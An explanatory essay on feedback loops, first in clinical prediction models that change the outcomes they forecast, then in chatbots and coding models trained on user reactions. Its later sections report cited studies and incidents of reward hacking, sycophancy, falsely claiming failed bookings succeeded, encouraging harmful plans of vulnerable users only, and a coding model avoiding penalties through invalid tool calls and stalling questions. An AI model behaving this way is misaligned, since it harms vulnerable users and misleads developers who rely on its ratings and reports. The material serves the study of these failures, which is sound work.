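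A model fitted to past records estimates a patient's risk under the care that similar patients received, so it can mislead decisions about whether to give that care. *The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. The plan was to treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had often given them intensive care that worked. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. QRISK3, a score that British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), has a similar weakness. It estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but some people in its development data started statins during those ten years. A patient may therefore get a low score because similar people later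 took the drug.

### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it to decide on treatment. They call it harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the earlier treatment policy, and a model can be both self-fulfilling and harmful.

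In one hypothetical example, a cancer center wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and reserves the treatment for patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center ends up treating the patients who don't benefit. The survival gap between the two groups widens, in line with the model's predictions.

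In a constructed example, a hospital has 100 patients in group A and 100 in group B. Treatment raises survival from 30% to 50% in A and from 70% to 80% in B. The hospital has always treated everyone, so a model fitted to its records correctly predicts 50% survival for A and 80% for B. Doctors take A's lower figure as a sign that treatment is futile and stop treating A.

| Policy | Survival in A | Survival in B | Deaths among 200 patients | AUROC (ties count half) |
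|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 50% | 80% | 70 | 0.66 |
| Treat only B | 30% | 80% | 90 | 0.75 |
| Treat only A | 50% | 70% | 80 | 0.60 |

Twenty more people die, but the model separates the groups better than before. If a shortage had forced the hospital to stop treating one group, choosing group B would have led to ten more deaths instead of twenty, but the AUROC would have fallen. Ranking the three policies by AUROC would put the one with the most deaths first. The doctors mistakenly treated a prediction of survival as a measure of how much the treatment helps.

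Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting with two groups of patients. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, the new rule treats only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors reserve treatment for patients predicted to do well, and the treatment helps both groups, the model is certain to be self-fulfilling. It harms patients if the hospital used to treat everyone, because one group loses a treatment that works. If the hospital used to treat no one, the model helps the group that now gets the treatment. The AUROC rises in both cases. Neither result depends on the model's accuracy on historical data.

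Often doctors do the reverse and treat the patients at highest risk, as with statins. A change in AUROC then has the opposite meaning:

| Who gets treatment under the new rule | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with good predictions | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with good predictions | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
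| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table works because only one group's treatment changes. A higher AUROC means that the gap in outcomes between the groups has widened, and the earlier policy shows which group's outcomes changed. In simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC of some rose by more than 0.1. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for checking a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper evaluation. The table has limited use in practice because few hospitals have treated everyone or no one, and patients differ in more than one respect.

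Calibration is more informative. In the constructed example, the model still predicts 50% survival for group A when only 30% survive, and a calibration check would find the error. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it did not change outcomes, either because treatment stayed the same or because treatment changed only where it has no effect. A model that was calibrated before deployment will therefore lose some calibration whether it improves outcomes or worsens them. The direction of the error helps to tell which happened, as long as nothing else changed at the same time.

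Retraining, the usual fix for poor calibration, would make matters worse here. The retrained model predicts 30% for group A, which removes the calibration error but gives doctors an even stronger reason to withhold treatment. The model is now performatively stable, and the new records contain no treated patients from group A whose outcomes could reveal the mistake.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop in a hypothetical intensive care unit. The unit offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, because the treatment is demanding and often causes complications. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO from such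 patients over the next five years, more of them die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the unit has no way to find out whether it would now save these patients.

Real ECMO models have a related flaw. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of these models, all of which used only patients who had received ECMO. Such data can't show how patients would have done without it, yet the stated main aim of 11 studies was to help doctors decide whom to put on ECMO. The radiotherapy and intensive-care cases are both invented, so it is unknown how often hospitals have harmed patients by using a self-fulfilling model.

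### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The opposite loop starts when a treatment works. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors prevent the drop by giving flagged patients fluids and hydrocortisone. As with the readmission model, the warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. The better the treatment works, the more the model appears to overestimate risk, and the hospital may abandon a tool that was protecting patients.

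When a model's measured performance falls, a hospital may retrain it. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) recommends software that monitors performance in the background and triggers an update when it deteriorates, alongside expert oversight and reports from users. But if performance fell because clinicians acted on the warnings and prevented the predicted outcomes, the update will train the model to rate similar patients as low risk.

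Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of a complication, treatment halves that risk, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%.

1. The first version predicts 40%. Doctors treat the group, and 20% have the complication.
2. The second version, trained on those patients, predicts 20%. Doctors don't treat, and 40% have the complication.
3. The third version, trained on the untreated patients, predicts 40% again, and the cycle repeats.

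Each version's predictions are exactly right for the patients it was trained on, but off by a factor of two for the patients whose treatment it guides. If there are 1,000 patients in each period, then every second period has 200 complications that treatment would have prevented.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, study what happens when doctors respond more gradually. In their mathematical model, a higher score always leads to more intervention, so a high score is followed by a lower one after retraining, and a low score by a higher one. As in the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues, the swings die out if the response is mild. They become permanent if raising the score by one percentage point near the balance point lowers the resulting risk by at least as much. Liley and colleagues compare this kind of retraining to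 a health service that vaccinates widely against influenza, sees few cases, and concludes that people no longer need the vaccine.

Patients can get too little treatment even when retraining no longer changes their risk score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, the score might settle at 30% after retraining. The prediction is then correct, but the patient gets milder treatment than a 50% risk would call for.

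A simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions suggests that the effect could be large. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged) after a single retraining on data that its own use had altered. When a hospital first used a model for kidney injury and then built one for deaths, the second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. A team that monitors each model separately could easily miss that the first model's use caused this loss. The researchers simulated the doctors' responses, so the loss in a real hospital depends on how often its doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatments work.

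### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland has faced this problem nationally. SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Re-admission and Admission) estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months. Public Health Scotland calculates the score every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores and arrange extra care. Version 3 came into use in 2012–13. Liley, Bohner and colleagues built version 4 from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018, when doctors could already see version 3 scores (*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, 2024).

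If a high score from version 3 led a doctor to follow a patient more closely, and this prevented an admission, the patient's risk factors would look less dangerous in the data used to train version 4. Replacing version 3 outright could then divert care from the patients it had been helping. The developers couldn't measure this effect, because version 3 was available across the country and they had no comparable population without it.

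Doctors would match the conditions under which version 4 was trained if they acted on version 3's score and then on version 4's. Because this is impractical, the developers proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. For instance, a patient with 40% on version 3 and 25% on version 4 would appear as 40%. The new version then can't lower anyone's score just because earlier care had worked. However, this approach slightly worsens AUROC and calibration, and some patients whose risk really has fallen will keep a high score and take up doctors' time.

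Version 4 was still worth having. The 50,000 people it ranked highest included about 4,000 more who later had an emergency admission than the 50,000 ranked highest by version 3. But taking the higher score guards only against underestimating risk. It doesn't measure the effect of version 3, and it relies on a formula fixed in 2012. A future version 5 would have to deal with the influence of both earlier scores.

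Public Health Scotland plans to keep version 4's parameters fixed and recalculate each person's score as new records arrive. A test model trained on data up to May 2014 showed no significant loss of performance when the developers applied it to later dates up to May 2017, so freezing the model for a few years may have little effect on performance in this case. According to the Vallejos Group's undated project page, *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, version 4 will soon replace version 3.

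### When retraining helps

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found that a fixed model did worse than retrained ones at a hospital in Western Australia. They trained a model on 133,814 emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict from triage information whether a patient would be admitted, then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. One copy stayed fixed, a second was retrained every three months and a third every six, each time on all the data so far.

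Retraining raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to about 0.89 and cut the average error in the predicted number of beds needed each day from 7.4 to between 4.0 and 4.5. Retraining every three months worked no better than retraining every six. Even the retrained models' bed forecasts became less accurate over the six years, although their AUROC improved. Williams and colleagues suggest that the large number of older records gave recent changes too little weight. The worst quarter was early 2022, during the region's first major COVID-19 wave.

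Like the earlier study of children's admissions, this one used past records that the model had not influenced, so it doesn't contradict the intensive-care simulation. It is good evidence for adaptation to outside changes. In its intended use, the model may also be less prone to feedback than a treatment score, because bed managers need only the expected total. But a forecast of a full ward might still make doctors more reluctant to admit borderline cases.

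### Remedies and their costs

A hospital can start by recording what happened after each prediction. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* quotes Dr. Vaid, one of the researchers behind the intensive-care simulation, urging health systems to track the people whom predictions affect. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a record of treatment alone doesn't show how the model affected the doctor's decision. If the model recommends a drug and the patient doesn't get it, the doctor may have disagreed, or the patient may have refused it after the doctor ordered it. If the patient does get it, the doctor might have prescribed it without the recommendation. The hospital therefore needs to record separately whether the doctor considered the recommendation, what the doctor decided, and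 what the patient received. Average override rates can also mislead, because overriding the model for high-risk patients has different consequences from overriding it equally often for low-risk patients.

Such logs make a drop in accuracy easier to interpret. If doctors usually followed the warnings and fewer patients fell ill than predicted, the warnings may have worked. But adding treatment to the model as an input doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with a New Zealand model for cardiovascular disease. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no medication" lowers the prediction to 8%. The drug is unlikely to cause the extra risk. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but isn't an input to the model.

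Causal methods try to remove this kind of distortion and predict a patient's outcome under each treatment option. In the constructed example with groups A and B, doctors would see that A's survival is 50% with treatment and 30% without, and would have no reason to call treatment futile. But the hospital had treated everyone, so its records can't be used to estimate the 30%. Randomized trials can compare treated and untreated patients, but they are often small and exclude many kinds of patients. Records from hospitals with different practices are more plentiful, but using them requires assuming that they include every important factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

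A held-out group needs fewer assumptions. The hospital picks some patients at random, calculates no score for them, gives them the usual care, and trains the next version on their records. It can't simply use patients who had a score but no treatment, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out how large the group should be. With N patients in total and n held out, the expected cost is

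k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Here k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. Holding out more patients leaves more of them without a score but makes the next model more accurate.

One example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure in pregnancy. Aspirin makes the condition less likely. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for the held-out group was 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313 women with almost the same number of expected cases, so the exact size matters little. The figures imply at most a few dozen extra cases among the held-out women, though they are based on published averages and synthetic data.

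Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that withholding the score from a few patients can be more ethical than giving everyone a biased one. They accept that this fails where leaving even one patient without a score is unacceptable. The group without scores can also stop being a fair comparison. Doctors may apply what they learned from the score to patients who have none, or may judge less well without it after coming to rely on it. Assigning each doctor to only one group would prevent the first of these two effects.

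Retraining on a held-out group would not by itself have saved the patients in group A. The model would have kept predicting 50% survival, and doctors would have kept taking that to mean treatment was futile. Someone would also have had to notice that 50% of the held-out patients in A survived, compared with 30% of the other patients in A.

A cluster-randomized trial makes this comparison directly by randomly assigning whole wards, hospitals or teams to work with or without the model, then comparing patient outcomes. In the constructed example, overall survival would be 55% with the model and 65% without it, regardless of any change in the AUROC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best test of whether a model is safe to deploy. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other changes in care over the same period can distort the result.

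The main drawbacks of such trials are expense and time. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that planning, running and publishing one can take several years, and the model may be out of date by then. If a hospital retrains its model every few months, the trial would have to test the whole updating procedure, because no single version would last until the end. A hospital group that plans to introduce a model in stages could randomize the order in which its sites receive it. This adds little cost and allows a comparison between sites with and without the model until the last site has it. After that, the group would need a held-out group to keep checking whether the model still helps.

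## What does a system learn when users' reactions are its reward?

In the hospital examples, the records used for retraining showed what had happened to patients. Chatbot developers usually have no such outcome to record, but they do have users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up or an angry follow-up message, and some train on these. A system trained this way learns to produce whatever people react well to. Often that is a good answer, but it can also be flattery or a false report of success that the user can't check.

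In March 2016, Microsoft tried having Tay, the Twitter chatbot described earlier, learn from the public. Tay's website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. After trolls taught Tay to post abuse, Microsoft took the chatbot offline and said it would bring Tay back only when the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

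Meta took more precautions with BlenderBot 3 in 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) argues that conversations with paid workers may not reflect what the public cares about, but it also cites Tay as a warning. Meta planned to train the model in large, separate batches instead of updating it while people talked to it, which left time to screen the data. The paper also describes algorithms that discount suspicious feedback, including one that learns which users to trust from their behavior across conversations.

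Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed about 228,000 conversations from August to November 2022 and found that about 30% of participants were either trying to provoke the chatbot or sending toxic messages. Ratings in the ordinary conversations were also unreliable. Paid reviewers judged 44% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate to be good. A thumbs-up carried little information, since the reviewers approved of 92% of liked messages and 85% of unrated ones. Xu and colleagues therefore combined users' feedback with the reviewers' judgments. The retrained chatbot, BlenderBot 3x, gave good responses 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%.

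Learning from the public can work when someone checks the ratings independently. But Meta aimed its precautions mainly at hostile or careless users, and later systems had problems with well-meaning users who liked the output they received.

### How a reaction becomes a reward

A reward signal is the number that training tries to increase. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how they built one at Meta from the heart emoji that people can attach to a chatbot's reply:

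1. They chose the signal. Hearts were easy to interpret and went along with loyalty. When the share of replies that got a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.
2. They trained a reward model, a second model that scores replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so they took a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained the reward model to estimate the probability that a given reply would get one.
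3. They trained the chatbot against those scores. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from moving too far from its original behavior.

In the standard mathematical treatment, step 3 has a simple solution. If the original model gives reply y with probability π₀(y), the reward is r(y), and β is the strength of the penalty, then the best new model gives y with a probability proportional to

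π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

This formula can turn users' slight preference into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a user states something false. The original model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time, and users rate agreement at 0.6 and correction at 0.5. Lowering β increases the pressure to satisfy users' preferences without changing those preferences. The trained model agrees 54% of the time with β = 0.1, 76% with β = 0.05, and 98% with β = 0.02.

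Sycophancy is excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. The usual version of the procedure, in which people compare replies, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a general result, that stronger optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among those with high reward scores. Where honest replies score higher, stronger optimization would favor honesty.

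Han and colleagues tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), based on expert annotators' judgments.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
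| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The goodbyes arose because people often give a heart as they end a conversation, which made replies containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes answered gibberish with one cheerful farewell after another. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without doing what it was meant to measure.

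Before Han and colleagues used the reward model to train a chatbot, its average score across ten earlier versions, none of them trained for hearts, had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave. After training, it still correctly predicted the direction of change in hearts, but more hearts no longer meant better replies. The model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Filtering the data barely helped with refusals, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to correct the problem.

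### Why training favors influencing the user

Training raises the probability of replies that were followed by good ratings. It does not distinguish a rating earned by solving the user's problem from one earned by changing the user's mood or concealing a mistake. If influencing the rater is the easiest way to increase the reward, training will tend to reinforce it. The developer's algorithm can then increase its reward by steering raters, just as the lender in the earlier loan example could reduce its prediction error by steering borrowers toward predictable outcomes.

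*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why users might reward a harmful reply. They may enjoy having their views confirmed. They may rate a reply before its bad effects appear. They may be unable to see what the system did, for example when it uses other software out of their sight. Some, like the trolls who targeted Tay, may want the system to misbehave.

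Paid annotators have some of the same weaknesses. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate a particular reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among annotators. When users do the rating, the conversation contains information about the rater, so training can produce different behavior toward different people.

### An experiment with simulated users

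Williams and colleagues tested this in 2024 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, labeled the especially well-rated and badly rated ones, trained on those labels, and started again with the new model. They used four settings:

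| Setting | Simulated situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewards encouragement | Encourage it, and even give advice on how to do it |
| Booking help | The booking software fails where the user can't see it, and the user dislikes hearing about errors | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
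| Advice on actions | The user is unsure about something harmful, such as trying smoking, and gives better ratings after doing it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original model behaved acceptably, except in some of its advice on actions. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

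At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, because most people with a drug problem would probably not give top marks to a chatbot that encouraged them to use drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Vulnerable users, whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others seemed independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

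The obvious remedies helped less than the researchers expected. They first mixed standard safety examples into each round of training. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior in the therapy setting fell only a little. But the models did better on public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie about whether bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter missed many of these replies because each one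 looked harmless on its own. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the models still became harmful from the borderline ones it let through.

Two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language often showed no change after training, even for the most harmful models. When 2% of the therapy users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's. General tests don't contain the cues that set off the behavior. A developer could have another model review the training conversations, which outside testers usually don't have. This review worked for blatant harm but could miss subtler kinds.

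The trained model's written reasoning would not have been a reliable warning either. When the researchers let it reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### What simulated users can and can't establish

The experiment shows that a common kind of training can produce targeted harm when some users reward it, but not how many real users would. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected trouble, and their instructions determined what the simulated users would reward. They acknowledge that their setup for advice on actions was unrealistic. They did not test real people because repeated deployment would have been costly and, for subjects like these, possibly unethical.

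Their main reply is that the conclusion holds even if only a small minority of users reward harmful replies. They also cite a study with human participants by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on people's ratings learned to convince raters that wrong answers were right. The study is evidence for the general mechanism but not for the targeting.

Han and colleagues had real users but found much milder effects. The chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye too often, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The effects may have been milder because they trained against a fixed reward model instead of collecting new reactions each round, and because most of the total reward came from helpfulness and safety. They also broke down the results by type of conversation, not by type of user, so they could have missed the chatbot targeting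 a small group.

Williams and colleagues mention that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive at most, because there were few such cases and other companies may train on feedback without disclosing it.

### Why averages hide targeting

A constructed example shows how harm to a few people can improve a system's overall results. Suppose 98% of users are ordinary and 2% are vulnerable, and that they give these average ratings:

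| | Ordinary users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty to everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.788 |
| Flattery to everyone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.312 |
| Honesty to ordinary users, flattery to vulnerable ones | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.802 |

Flattering everyone would sharply lower the average rating, and any test would reveal the drop. Flattering only the vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the total, raises the average by 0.014. The gain is always 0.7 times the share of vulnerable users, so even a tiny share produces one. Training that maximizes the average will therefore favor targeted flattery whenever the model can tell the two groups apart.

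A developer comparing the honest and targeting versions would see slightly higher satisfaction with the targeting one and might release it. Breaking down the ratings by group would make that version look even better, because vulnerable users' satisfaction rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Reading a random sample of conversations might not help much, because a sample of 100 would contain two vulnerable users on average, and 13% of such samples would contain none. To find the problem, the developer has to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether the advice was sound, and look specifically at the people most at risk.

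The example assumes that the model can identify vulnerable users perfectly. If it can't, flattering a user increases the expected reward only when the chance that the user is vulnerable is above 5/12, or about 42%. With 2% vulnerable users overall, a cue would have to be 35 times as common among them as among ordinary users to raise the chance that far. The background descriptions in the simulation made vulnerable users fairly easy to identify. A short real conversation may contain no cue that strong, but a long one or a persistent memory of earlier conversations could.

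### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented large-scale failure was OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a detailed account.

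OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it trained the model on examples of ideal responses, then used reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of feedback and memory, and more recent data. One change added a reward signal computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

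OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its account doesn't include the weights, but an example with invented numbers illustrates the effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a balanced answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. The balanced answer has the higher total as long as the thumbs signal makes up less than a quarter of the reward. Above a quarter, the flattering answer has the higher total, even though its primary score is still lower.

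Before release, the update's results generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with other users'. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its published principles for model behavior discouraged it.

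Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good test results. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

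In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. The longer account added changes to the release process:

- Problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the A/B tests look good.
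- Evaluations for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

How much the thumbs signal contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, one of OpenAI's model designers said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's account doesn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have helped separate these causes.

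A test could have caught this failure before release, since the model flattered people openly in ordinary conversations. The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which favor a model that has learned to please people. The update had trained the model to earn that same kind of reaction.

### What OpenAI has reported since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) describes a more direct approach. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy during training and gave sycophantic ones a lower reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less among paying users.

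These are large improvements, and the second measurement comes from real traffic. However, both are averages, so they could miss flattery aimed at a small group. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, warns that penalizing the sycophancy people notice may teach a model to flatter in ways they don't notice, though it accepts that subtler flattery would be a large improvement in the short term. The worry is reasonable, because a filter against lying led to quieter discouragement in the booking experiment, but nobody has shown that GPT-5 learned subtler flattery.

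OpenAI also continued to learn from users' behavior. GPT-5 came with a router, which selects the model that answers each request, and OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) described an update for people in distress, made with more than 170 mental health experts. The standard for responses came from these specialists rather than from users' ratings, and the update reduced responses that fell short of it by 65% to 80%.

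A reward's effects can spread beyond the setting it was meant for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful style in an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. After the release of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins.

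The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found that some of the model's own outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, had been used as examples in later training, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4.

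OpenAI's developers designed the reward that caused the goblins, so users' ratings were not responsible. Unlike the goblins, the harmful behavior in the simulation of therapy users stayed confined to a small group. This is probably because ordinary users in the simulation gave harmful encouragement bad ratings, which taught the model not to offer it to them, while little in OpenAI's training discouraged occasional goblins. If so, the behaviors most likely to stay hidden in a small group are those that most people would object to.

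### Sycophancy without user ratings

Models can become sycophantic before anyone trains them on users' reactions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several kinds of sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. The largest increase generally came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, rather than from later training on preferences. Validation of the user and reluctance to be direct both rose sharply at this stage in every family. Some kinds of sycophancy, such as accepting the user's framing of a question, were already common in base models.

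*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports an experiment that tracked a 52-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on human preferences. The model increasingly adjusted its feedback and answers to suit the user, but there was no clear trend in how often it repeated users' mistakes.

These findings are evidence against the idea that ratings cause all sycophancy, and they mean that a developer who ignores thumbs-up data can still end up with a flattering chatbot. They are less informative about what happens when a company keeps retraining a released model on live reactions, because they follow models through development. The two explanations are also compatible, because in the formula for step 3 the trained model's behavior depends on both the original model's habits and the reward. A model that already agrees too often can therefore reach a given level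 of sycophancy with less reward from users.

### Cursor's training on live coding work

Cursor's coding model Composer is a more favorable case for learning from users. As described earlier, Cursor can turn users' responses into a new version of the model about every five hours. Jackson and colleagues report that, in A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but a programmer who keeps an edit has to work with that code afterward, so a kept edit is better evidence of quality than a heart on a chat message.

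The training also led to two reward hacks. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose a successful edit earns +1, a failed one earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

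In the second hack, which looked more like good behavior, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it hadn't written couldn't lower the reward. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking more of them never became a disadvantage. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the share.

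Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use creates more opportunities for reward hacking than training in a simulation, because every step from data collection to the reward calculation can have a flaw to exploit. They argue, though, that hacks in live use are less likely to go unnoticed. In a simulation, a model that exploits a flaw just gets a higher score, whereas real users who are trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack helps developers find a flaw to fix. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition".

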